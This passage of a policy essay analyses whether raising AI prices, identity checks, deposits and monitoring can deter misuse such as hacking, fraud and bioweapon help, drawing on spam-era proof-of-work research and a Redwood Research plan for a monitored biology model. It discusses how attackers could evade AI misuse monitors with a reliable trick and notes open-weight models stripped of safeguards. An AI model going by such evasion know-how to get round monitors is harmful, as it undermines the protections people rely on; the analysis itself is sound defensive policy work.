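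All these estimates use benchmark scores as a stand-in for dangerous ability, but none of Epoch's five benchmarks involves breaking into a company or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. The rate at which prices fall also varies a lot, even between similar tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Some models may also have seen test questions in training. Zhu could check nine benchmarks for this and found possible signs of it in six. Without those six, estimated prices fell much more slowly under two of three statistical methods. If scores exaggerate progress, useful abilities get cheaper more slowly than the formula implies, and a price barrier lasts longer.

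### The open-weight limit

The formula also assumes that every provider raises its prices. But no provider sets the price of an open-weight model, so once one has the ability an attacker needs, the price of closed models no longer deters that attacker. Musser found that open-weight models limit how much monitoring can add to a propagandist's costs. They also limit how long a price rise can deter misuse.

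Suppose an attacker can just afford today's price for a new ability, and open-weight models will match that ability in L years. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a k-fold price rise on closed models delays the attacker by ln k ÷ ln 13 years or by L years, whichever is shorter. Raising the price more than 13^L-fold adds no further delay. That limit is 2.4-fold if open-weight models lag by four months and 4.5-fold if they lag by seven.

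The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI gave both kinds of model 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a Claude model that was five months older. AISI cautions that the result does not predict how future open-weight models will compare.

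In a separate study, which The Decoder also covered, Lyptus Research estimated the lag at about 5.7 months on 291 tasks. It also found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks that take a person 10.5 hours with ten million tokens, compared with 3.1 hours with two million. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up part of the lag by using more tokens, as Ord expected of weaker models in general. Ten million output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $1.80.

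In biology, the gap between open-weight and closed models was already small in 2025. Zhang reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on troubleshooting and on the practical knowledge that laboratory workers gain from experience. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. At least on that test, a would-be weapon maker limited to open-weight models would have lost very little capability.

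The lag does not always shrink. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the performance gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being free to download. Because Chinese developers supply many of the best open-weight models, this change could lengthen the lag considerably, and larger price rises would then delay misuse for longer.

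Raising the cost of running models would not undo past releases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Hosting websites can take models down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a committed attacker needs to find only one remaining copy.

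### Running a model at home

An attacker who downloads a large open-weight model still has to buy or rent data-center chips. Once a model small enough for a home computer can do the job, an attacker who owns a good gaming computer pays only for electricity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Even if every hosting company raised its prices, including those that run open-weight models, increases beyond about 13-fold would not further delay an attacker with a gaming computer.

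For some kinds of harm, that point may already have passed. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated how much computing power an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images, using only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, a small fraction of the number in the largest open-weight models. Puri took the scale of each campaign from a real case, such as the automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum, and broke the campaign down into pieces of text, images and audio. Puri then measured what each piece required on an Nvidia V100, an old data-center chip, and varied uncertain quantities such as message length.

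Nearly all the campaigns were feasible on consumer hardware. Ten V100s would have been enough for every campaign, even at the highest estimate, and Puri found that such a system would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. The fraud and propaganda operations in earlier sections could pay for it with one month's budget.

The study measured whether the computers were fast enough, but not whether the campaigns would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for all of these tasks, but cites an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a group of people. Small models are also improving quickly. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to reach one particular average score fell about tenfold in a year. None of the campaigns involved finding new software flaws or making weapons, tasks for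 which a stronger model matters more.

Puri also calculated how much computing power honest users need. Several common uses, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls, each took more than any of the harmful campaigns. A hardware limit or tax strict enough to stop the fraudsters would therefore affect hospitals and call centers first.

### Old abilities and new ones

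*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone, including the companies that spend the most, gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). In the paper's example, training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same reasoning applies to the cost of running a model.

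The biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous ability first, and others get it later as prices fall. A price barrier therefore only delays attackers' access to any given ability, but while prices keep falling, there is always a newer one they can't yet afford. How much this helps depends on whether older abilities stop being dangerous once defenders have better ones.

Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders' advantage shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling. Scam emails may already be near one. If a cheap model's email convinces nearly everyone a better one would, a barrier around the best models does little to protect people from scams. Hacking seems far from a ceiling, since Mythos Preview produced many more exploits than Opus 4.6. The newest model can find flaws that older models miss, so a few months of exclusive use would help defenders.

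### More people to keep out

Sytsma's RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) models a government that tries to keep a dangerous AI ability from people it does not trust. As in Becker's theory, a somewhat higher cost changes the decisions only of actors near the margin, which Sytsma calls the adoption margin. As technology improves, the cost falls and the margin moves, so more actors want the ability. The gap between the number who want it and the number the government will tolerate widens every year, even if the government does nothing differently.

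In Sytsma's framework, the controls fail if the burden of enforcement outgrows what the government can sustain. Failure requires three conditions at once, and policy can influence two of them, so it is not inevitable. The report recommends raising the cost of acquisition to gain time, for example through export controls or rules on access to cloud computing, and choosing enforcement methods whose burden grows slowly as the number of actors rises.

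An example shows why the second recommendation matters. Suppose ten untrusted groups would pay today's cost for some ability, and five times as many would pay for it each time the cost falls tenfold. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the number of groups grows about sixfold a year, from 10 now to 60 after one year and 360 after two. If watching one group costs $100,000 a year, an agency with $50 million a year can watch 500 groups. After 26 months, there will be more groups than it can watch.

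Raising the cost of the ability tenfold would give the agency another 11 months, as in the delay formula, while doubling its budget would give it less than 5 months. But if the cost of enforcement grew only with the square root of the number of groups, so that four times as many groups cost twice as much to police, the agency would last twice as long, or more than four years. The cost of checks run by a few suppliers of laboratory materials might grow this way, because each new customer adds little to it.

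Sytsma concludes that governments should use the time a cost barrier provides to control the other inputs an attacker needs to cause harm with an AI ability. Those inputs may stay scarce after the models become cheap and common, and they account for nearly all of a weapons project's budget.

### Chip controls

Higher costs can also slow down states and large companies, which hardly notice token prices but need enormous numbers of chips. Old abilities get cheaper, but staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI programs, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Cheaper models are still useful to a country, but they may lag behind those of its adversaries.

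The United States has tried to raise the cost of running AI models for China by restricting exports of advanced chips. Chinese developers got around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

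That is a forecast from people with an interest in the outcome, and the rule is too new to have shown any effect. But the shortage of chips is real. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some chips also get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, which would be about 75,000 H100s at Zhang's price of $40,000 each.

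Chip controls could indirectly affect a fraud crew with a gaming computer by slowing the release of open-weight models, though they would not stop it. Moonshot publishes open-weight models that attackers everywhere can use. If it released them every twelve months instead of every six, the average wait for a new ability to appear in its next release would rise from three months to six. If other open-weight developers slowed down as much, a lag of five months would become eight, and the largest price rise on closed models that still added delay would grow from 2.9-fold to 5.5-fold. The same controls would also delay honest users who rely on free models.

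### What the time is worth

A delay of eleven months prevents at most eleven months of harm from an ability, unless someone uses the time to make the ability less dangerous. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) considers a developer that gives selected defenders access to a model before releasing it publicly. This head start helps only if the defenders put their protection in place before the public release and before attackers get an equally good substitute, for example by theft or from a foreign competitor.

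Commey treats both the attackers' search and the defenders' work as random processes with a constant rate. If s is the number of substitutes that attackers would find per year on average, d is the same rate for defenders finishing their work, and w is the length of the head start in years, the defenders' chance of finishing in time is:

d/(d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)w))

In Commey's baseline, s is 0.95, so sophisticated attackers take about a year on average. The table applies this to the delays from doubling the price and raising it tenfold, treating the time when attackers cannot afford the model as the head start.

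| Average time defenders need | 3-month head start | 11-month head start | Unlimited head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 80% | 81% |
| 12 months | 20% | 43% | 51% |

A longer head start soon stops helping quick defenders, because most of them have already finished. Slow defenders gain more from extra months, but even an unlimited head start gives them only about an even chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute. Cutting the time defenders need from twelve months to three helps more than lengthening the head start from three months to eleven.

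A general price rise is also a poor way to give defenders a head start, because they have to pay it too. In Commey's model, a restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. In the baseline, these attackers take about 1.05 years, compared with 1.43 for defenders. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be unable to pay for a scan that a ransomware gang can easily afford. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by giving Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of rationing it by price. However, casual attackers have few substitutes, and Commey notes that the harm they would do can be reason enough to keep a restriction.

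A delay of a few months can help most with software, because a repaired flaw is gone for good on every machine that installs the fix. But Lbath and colleagues noted that companies can take more than six months to install a fix widely. The three-month delay from doubling the price would end well before then. The eleven-month delay from a tenfold rise would be long enough if defenders found and fixed the flaw within the first five months. However, open-weight models could catch up in four to seven months and cut that delay short. AISI warns that the shrinking lag of open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

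Fraud victims cannot install a fix, but banks could use a delay to add checks on transfers. If nobody does such work, people will just lose their savings later. Defending against biological attacks is harder still. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favor attackers so heavily that even a much better model would not be enough for a defense. Nobody can make a vaccine against a virus that an attacker has not yet designed. A government could use the delay to stockpile protective masks or introduce stricter checks by companies that sell dangerous materials, but it would need to know which ability was coming and start before the price fell.

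## Which costs fall harder on attackers than on honest users?

A general price rise drives away whoever values the model least, because the bill depends on how much people use it, not on what they use it for. Suppose a student would pay up to $30 a month for a model, a hospital's security team up to $2,000, and a ransomware gang up to $20,000. A price of $50 a month would drive away the student, and a price of $3,000 would also drive away the security team, leaving only the gang.

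A cost keeps attackers out without driving honest users away if it is more than access is worth to attackers and less than it is worth to honest users. When everyone faces the same cost, this can work only if attackers value access less than honest users do. That is plausible for a bored student who considers asking a model to write a virus, but not for the gang. To exclude the gang and keep the security team, a provider would need a condition that costs the gang at least $18,000 more than it costs the team.

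### Conditions that cost impostors more

Welfare programs have the same problem, since a government wants to help people in need but can't always tell who is pretending. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) uses the word "ordeal" for a burden that benefits nobody but discourages some applicants, such as a tedious form. In the paper's example, one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. If applying reduces well-being by 11 units, the first applicant still gains 89 overall, but the second would lose 1 and so doesn't apply.

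An ordeal deters the applicants a government wants to discourage because they have less to gain. But if a gang gains 100 from a model and a student gains 10, the same ordeal excludes the student. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that a restriction has to burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients.

One way to do that is to provide help in a form that impostors don't want. In another of their examples, a government pays $5,000 to people who report very low incomes. The poor recipients spend $2,000 a year on cheap housing, but others have hidden earnings and live somewhere better. If the government replaces $2,000 of the cash with cheap housing, the poor recipients lose nothing, while the impostors get something they hardly value. An AI provider could similarly offer to search for flaws only in code that the customer has proved it owns. This would barely affect the hospital's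 security team but would deny the gang nearly everything it wanted. The method works less well for open-source software, because a gang could pose as one of the many companies that use it.

Waiting time is a less reliable filter. *Strategic sorting* (Zeckhauser 2020) describes a free clinic where a long line discourages people who are not very sick and people who can pay for faster care elsewhere. The line picks out the right patients only if waiting is about equally hard for everyone. A sick single parent with three children may be unable to wait, while someone with a mild complaint may be happy to sit and read a magazine. Similarly, a two-week approval process for a security model could shut out a hospital in the middle of a cyberattack but not an attacker who can wait.

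### Computation as postage

Spammers can send millions of emails because each one costs them almost nothing. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle before each email, instead of charging money. The puzzle might take 10 seconds to solve, and the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a spammer can't reuse an answer. Someone who sends 20 emails a day would hardly notice 200 seconds of background work, but a million emails would keep one computer busy for 116 days.

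Dwork and Naor proposed letting recipients exempt friends and mailing lists, and letting organizations with a good reason to send bulk mail pay a fee to skip the puzzles. But the simplest version of the idea puts a puzzle on every email, and Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard those puzzles would have to be.

Running a computer cost a spammer an estimated $1 a day. Spammers were charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per email, but they had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and sellers of profitable products such as mortgages could afford that again. At 0.1 cents, a spammer would need to send 2,000 emails a day from each computer to make $1 in profit from it. To prevent a computer from sending that many, the puzzle it had to solve before each email would have to take at least 43 seconds.

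The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which is far below a limit of 2,000. But spammers would buy fast machines, and the same puzzle could take four times as long on the slowest ones. Spammers also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, reducing spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 emails per computer per day, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes.

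Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with a day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Depending on the limit, the puzzles would have left 0.6% or 1.6% of customers unable to send all their email that day. Measured hour by hour, the puzzles would have inconvenienced 5% or 13% of customers. These shares are higher because many people switch on a computer shortly before they send something, while a spammer's machine runs all night.

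Clayton argued in a later mailing-list post, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, that a proof-of-work requirement honest senders can meet stops only the least profitable spam, because spammers have more computers, some stolen and some bought with their earnings. According to an article on CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked computers had made the scheme unusable. An AI provider that relies on price to deter misuse has the same two problems, because stolen API keys let attackers spend other people's money and the most profitable attackers can afford to pay.

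### A charge that depends on reputation

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, replied that senders don't all have to do the same amount of computation. They cited research in which more than 95% of email from previously unknown addresses was malicious. In their scheme, each email from a new address requires about 346 seconds of computation. The requirement falls to 50 seconds as the address builds up a record of harmless email, and rises again if a filter flags a message as spam.

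They calculated that a sender whom the filter flags once in a week would need an average of 317 seconds of computing time per email, and an ordinary sender 13 seconds. The 13-second figure must be a mistake, because their formula never requires less than 50 seconds. A later version, Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), gives 349 seconds for spammers and 52 for honest senders. At 52 seconds each, a computer can send 69 emails an hour. Laurie and Clayton had found that a limit of 83 would hinder 5% of customers, so Liu's scheme would still inconvenience at least that many.

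Liu assumed that filters catch 99% of spam and wrongly flag 1% of honest email. How much harder the system is on spammers depends heavily on these rates. As a simplified example, suppose sending an email takes 10 seconds of computing, or 350 if the filter flagged the sender's previous one. With Liu's filter, spammers need an average of 347 seconds per email and honest senders need 13. If the filter caught only 5% of spam and still flagged 1% of honest email, spammers would need 27 seconds, about twice as long as honest senders.

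A provider with a 99% accurate filter could also block the messages it flags. Requiring computation instead makes mistakes less serious, because a wrongly flagged sender loses a few minutes of computing time rather than the email. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* went further and proposed requiring computation only for messages that look like spam. Liu and Camp's approach is hardest on new senders, because it treats them as suspicious at first. In a simpler version of their scheme, a new sender's first 14 emails take 82 minutes of computation.

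AI providers could use reputation in a similar way, for example by giving new accounts low limits that rise over months of harmless use. An attacker could buy an old account, which would cost more than opening a new one, but an honest new customer would have to wait months for higher limits.

### Anubis and the web crawlers

Website owners have recently revived computational postage to keep out AI companies' crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Iaso, who developed the Anubis tool, explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that a visitor's browser has to solve a puzzle before the site opens, and can then use the site for a week without solving another.

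Solving the puzzle that Anubis requires before letting a visitor into a site costs almost nothing. Ormandy (2025) calculated in *Anubis* that a small cloud computer, of a kind Google provides for free, could solve one in about a thirtieth of a second. It would need six minutes a week to get into 11,508 sites, Ormandy's rough guess at the number using Anubis. Making the puzzle harder would not help much. The same computer would need 34 minutes per site if the puzzle were 65,536 times harder. At a hypothetical rental price of one cent an hour, a crawler's operator would pay about half a cent per site, but few human readers would wait half an hour to see a web page.

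Anubis nevertheless kept many crawlers out, at least for a while, because, according to Iaso, most of them could not run JavaScript, the language in which browsers solve the puzzle. The obstacle was therefore missing software, which a crawler's developers need to add only once. Corbet, who runs the Linux news site LWN, expected them to do so as soon as Anubis got in their way. According to Scrappey, Anubis blocked most crawlers on the code-hosting site Codeberg for several months, but Codeberg reported in August 2025 that many crawlers could now solve the puzzles.

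Iaso acknowledges and regrets that Anubis shuts out people who use text-only browsers or have old computers they can't update. These readers are worse off than the crawlers' operators because they can't hire a programmer to get around the problem.

### Charging more for bulk purchases

Domain sellers could also charge honest customers less than criminals, because spammers and phishers need many names and most other people need one or two. In *Domain Registration Policy Strategies and the Fight against Online Crime*, Szurdi and Christin (2018) judged how several policies would likely affect each group. The table gives some of their judgments for the case where most registries adopt the policy.

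| Policy | Affects criminals | Burdens ordinary customers | Burdens people who need anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small price rise | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Large price rise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strict identity checks | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Higher prices for bulk buyers, with identity checks | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Fines or deposits | No | Slightly | No |
| Fees for registries that depend on how much abuse they allow | Yes | No | No |

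Szurdi and Christin assume that most ordinary customers would accept a price rise of less than 100% and that many would leave if the price rose tenfold. They cite an estimate that a domain would have to cost at least $100 to make spam unprofitable if security companies only blocklisted it. Less than $3 would be enough if the domain were shut down completely. Better enforcement can therefore deter spam as much as raising the price more than thirtyfold, without charging honest customers anything extra.

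Their favorite policy is a price that rises with the number of domains a customer owns. In one formula they consider, the total price is proportional to the square of that number. If one name costs $10, ten names cost $1,000. A criminal would avoid this by spreading the purchases over several false identities, so the policy depends on what a false identity costs:

| Cost of a false identity | Names bought with each | Criminal's cost per name |
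|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $15 |
| $40 | 2 | $40 |
| $250 | 5 | $100 |
| $1,000 | 10 | $200 |

These figures assume the criminal chooses the cheapest split. A false identity would have to cost $250 for the price per name to reach the $100 needed to stop spam.

Charging higher rates to bulk buyers would suit AI much less well than it suits domain names. Szurdi and Christin argue that honest customers have few reasons to own more than a couple of domains. Hospitals, software companies and call centers, however, have good reasons to buy billions of tokens. A hundred answers might help someone build a weapon, and they would be charged at the lowest rate.

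### A biology model with passport checks

When GPT-4 was the leading model, the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed combining a higher price with deterrents that depend on the user's identity and conduct. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* suggests that a developer remove sensitive biology from its main model's training data and sell a separate biology model at about five times the price. Customers would have to submit a passport or similar proof of identity. Several AI monitors would examine each question and answer, and human experts would review the most suspicious ones. The developer would permanently ban anyone who tried to get help with a biological attack and report them to the FBI.

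The proposal relies on attackers needing a lot of help. Redwood Research assumes that a catastrophic project would take at least hundreds of questions, and uses 100 for its calculation. If the monitors flag 0.1% of harmless questions for human review and catch each dangerous one with a probability of just 5%, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is:

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

Redwood Research also considers whether an attacker might need only a few brilliant answers, between 1 and 30, but thinks such answers would probably not help much. If they did, the monitors would be much less reliable. An attacker would have a 21% chance of getting 30 answers without being noticed, and a 60% chance of getting ten.

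The calculation also assumes that every question has a separate 5% chance of detection. In practice, a trick that fools the monitors once may fool them again. The table keeps the average chance for a single question at 5%, but supposes that some attackers know a trick that always works:

| Dangerous questions asked | Caught if nobody has a trick | Caught if 10% of attackers have one | Caught if half have one |
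|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 33% |
| 30 | 79% | 74% | 48% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 90% | 50% |

An attacker whose trick always works is never caught, however many questions they ask, so the detection rate can't exceed the share of attackers who lack such a trick. Redwood Research acknowledges that its plan would fail against someone who could consistently get past all the monitors. It suggests using a varied set of monitors so that no single trick works on them all, and hopes that bans would prevent attackers from practicing. But attackers could practice on open-weight models, as Redwood Research's own test teams would. Detection may also be more likely than the formula predicts if monitors have access to a user's earlier questions, because they may then detect a project whose individual questions look innocent.

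A large number of attackers could also defeat the system. If 200 people each asked 100 dangerous questions, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one escaped detection, even if the system had a 99.4% chance of catching each person. Redwood Research proposes a rule requiring the developer to shut down the biology model or make the monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations are open at once. If attackers arrived one at a time and investigators opened cases immediately, the chance that anyone escaped before the fourth case would be only about 2%. The rule would help much less if the attackers all started in the same month.

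### What the higher price adds

Redwood Research gives two reasons for the fivefold price. The higher price would encourage customers to use the ordinary model when they can, and it would pay for the safeguards. Redwood doesn't give attackers' inability to afford it as a reason.

At Fable's rate, with ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every visible one, an attacker would pay $44 for 100 answers of 750 words each. If the price rose fivefold, the attacker would pay $220, or $176 more. An honest laboratory whose 100 researchers each asked 20 questions every working day would get about 500,000 such answers a year, and its annual bill would rise from $220,000 to $1.1 million, an increase 5,000 times as large as the attacker's.

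The extra charge of $1.76 per answer could pay for a lot of monitoring, though. If a human review costs $5, the charge would cover checks on about one answer in three, compared with 0.1% in Redwood Research's example. If better monitoring doubled the chance of detection per question from 5% to 10%, an attacker who needed 30 answers would have a 4% chance of going unnoticed instead of 21%. A higher price would do far more good by funding monitoring than by straining the attacker's budget, provided the developer spent the money that way.

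A provider that reviewed only 0.1% of answers would need to charge much less than five times the original price. Half a cent per answer would cover the reviewers, and the laboratory would pay $2,500 a year toward them.

For cybercrime, Redwood Research thought a separate model would be impractical, because the main model would be able to hack anyway. It also thought the monitoring wouldn't need to be as reliable, since limiting attackers to 100,000 harmful requests might be enough to keep damage below $100 million. That estimate looks dated now that about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview have turned up several dozen possible flaws in OpenBSD.

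### What an identity check costs an attacker

Szurdi and Christin report that a large verification company charged between 50 cents and $2 to check a customer's identity. An honest customer also spends a few minutes finding a passport. An attacker who fears being identified has to buy a false identity or an account that somebody else has already verified.

The black-market price of an account is a useful measure of how good a check is. For example, if unverified accounts sold for 20 cents and phone-verified ones for $1, the phone check would add only 80 cents per account to an attacker's costs. Szurdi and Christin expected identity documents that match a credit card to be scarcer and more expensive than ones that don't. They also recommended a live face scan, which takes more skill to fake. They did not know the price of a false identity that would pass such checks, so they treated it as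 an unknown in their model.

The price of an account matters more when the provider also bans people, because a banned attacker has to pay for a new one. The table uses invented account prices. It assumes the provider detects 5% of dangerous biology questions and 0.1% of scam messages, and closes the account each time.

| Price of a verified account | Total for 100 biology questions | Total for a million scam messages |
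|---|---|---|
| $1 | $6 | $1,000 |
| $50 | $300 | $50,000 |
| $1,000 | $6,000 | $1 million |

The hypothetical fraud crew that makes $2,500 from a million messages could afford accounts at $1 but not at $50. A group with $50,000 to spend on a weapon could afford them even at $1,000. Identity checks can therefore make mass fraud unprofitable at a fairly low account price, but someone who needs only a few answers has more reason to fear arrest than the price of an account. That fear depends on whether the account is tied to a real identity. Phone checks do little to create that fear, which may be why Nosyk and colleagues found no sign that they deterred phishers more than honest customers.

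### Deposits

Suppose a provider takes a $1,000 deposit from each customer and returns it after a year unless the customer seriously breaks the rules. If the provider wrongly keeps one honest customer's deposit in a thousand, and the money would otherwise have earned 5% interest, the deposit costs an honest customer about $51 on average. An attacker with a 99.4% chance of detection would expect to lose $994 plus the interest. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the honest customer's is much higher than a price increase can achieve, but it depends on accurate detection, as Liu's scheme does.

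Deposits still exclude honest people who can't spare the money. A student who would pay $30 a month probably doesn't have $1,000 to leave with an AI company, though a ransomware gang does. An attacker could also pay the deposit with a stolen card. A provider that keeps forfeited deposits makes money from accusing its customers of misuse, so an independent body should decide disputes or receive the forfeited deposits.

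Two companies tried to discourage spam by threatening senders with financial loss or a lawsuit, though neither threat would deter a sender nobody could find. IronPort's Bonded Sender program had bulk mailers put up money as a guarantee of good behavior. Laurie and Clayton thought it might help with mailing lists, where the senders are established organizations with reputations to protect. According to Ormandy, Habeas licensed short haiku for companies to put in their emails so that filters could let those emails through, and it sued spammers who copied the poems.

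Szurdi and Christin were skeptical of deposits for domain names because deposits might put off ordinary customers, and they thought registries were unlikely to adopt them. They preferred to require deposits only for suspicious purchases, such as a name that resembles a famous brand. They also thought fines could discourage otherwise law-abiding people from lending their identities to criminals. That could matter for AI too, since some attackers use accounts that other people have opened.

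Charging the middleman may be easier than charging the attacker. Szurdi and Christin thought it promising to tie the fees that registries or registrars pay to the number of abusive domain names they sell. An AI provider could do the same with companies that resell access to its models. A reseller has a business to lose and knows more about its customers than the provider does. However, unauthorized resellers would not agree to such fees.

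### Vetted access for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic vet customers for some of their strongest hacking tools, and OpenAI charges approved customers two and a half times as much for GPT-6 Cyber as for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the vetting works, the higher price falls almost entirely on defenders. A security team that generated 200 million output tokens would pay $20,000 for GPT-6 Cyber and $8,000 for Astra, while a gang that failed the vetting would pay nothing for either. The extra $12,000 may reflect a better product or pay for the vetting.

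Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory suggests that a provider with good vetting could give defenders discounts or free credits. They showed that restricting who can claim a benefit lets a government make the benefit larger, because fewer impostors will come forward. In their worked example, limiting how much recipients could earn raised by 26% the largest transfer that would not attract impostors, and left the intended recipient better off overall. But an impostor who passed a provider's vetting would get a subsidized attack, so the vetting would need to improve as the subsidy grew.

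Vetting alone does not help defenders who have no money, such as the volunteers who maintain many widely used programs. Giving them token credits for 500 searches would cost a provider about $10 million, if each search cost as much as the OpenBSD one. The volunteers would still need time to check the results and fix the flaws.

Others could pay but might not qualify. A bank's identity is easy to confirm, but an independent researcher who publishes under a nickname is much harder to judge, and so is a software business with 50 employees and no security staff. Excluding that business would leave a serious gap, since cheap AI makes it a more attractive target. An approved security firm could search its code and hand over only the fixes. The business would get most of the benefit without access to the model, and a gang posing as a small business would gain little.

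### Privacy and mistakes

Monitoring for a very rare crime means reading many innocent questions. Suppose people ask a biology model 100 million questions a year, and ten attackers ask 100 dangerous ones each. At Redwood Research's rates, human reviewers would see about 100,000 harmless questions and 50 dangerous ones, or 2,000 harmless for each dangerous one. Some of the harmless ones would concern unpublished research or a patient's illness. The laboratory with 500,000 answers a year would have about 500 reviewed. If the reviewers wrongly judged 1% of those malicious, they would ban five of its 100 researchers.

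Redwood Research concedes that privacy concerns could prevent this kind of monitoring on a company's main models. It suggests removing some personal details before review and telling customers not to expect their questions to be private. That may be acceptable for a specialized biology service that professionals use at work, but it is much harder to justify for a general chatbot that people also consult about their health, marriages and politics.

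Identity checks exclude people who have no suitable documents and endanger some who do. Szurdi and Christin mention political activists and survivors of abuse, who may have good reasons to hide their names. An attacker with a stolen passport gives up no privacy, so a poorly designed check could burden these honest users more than it burdens attackers.

The burden is smaller if providers require identification only for the few abilities that could do severe harm, such as advanced virology or writing working exploits, which most people never need. Szurdi and Christin also suggest giving domain owners pseudonyms, so that researchers can see which domains belong to the same person without learning who it is. In a version for AI, an independent company would check each user's passport and send the provider only a code unique to that person. The provider could then ban someone permanently without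 knowing their name. Attackers would still have reason to worry, because a court could order the company to reveal the name, but activists would have to trust both the company and the courts.
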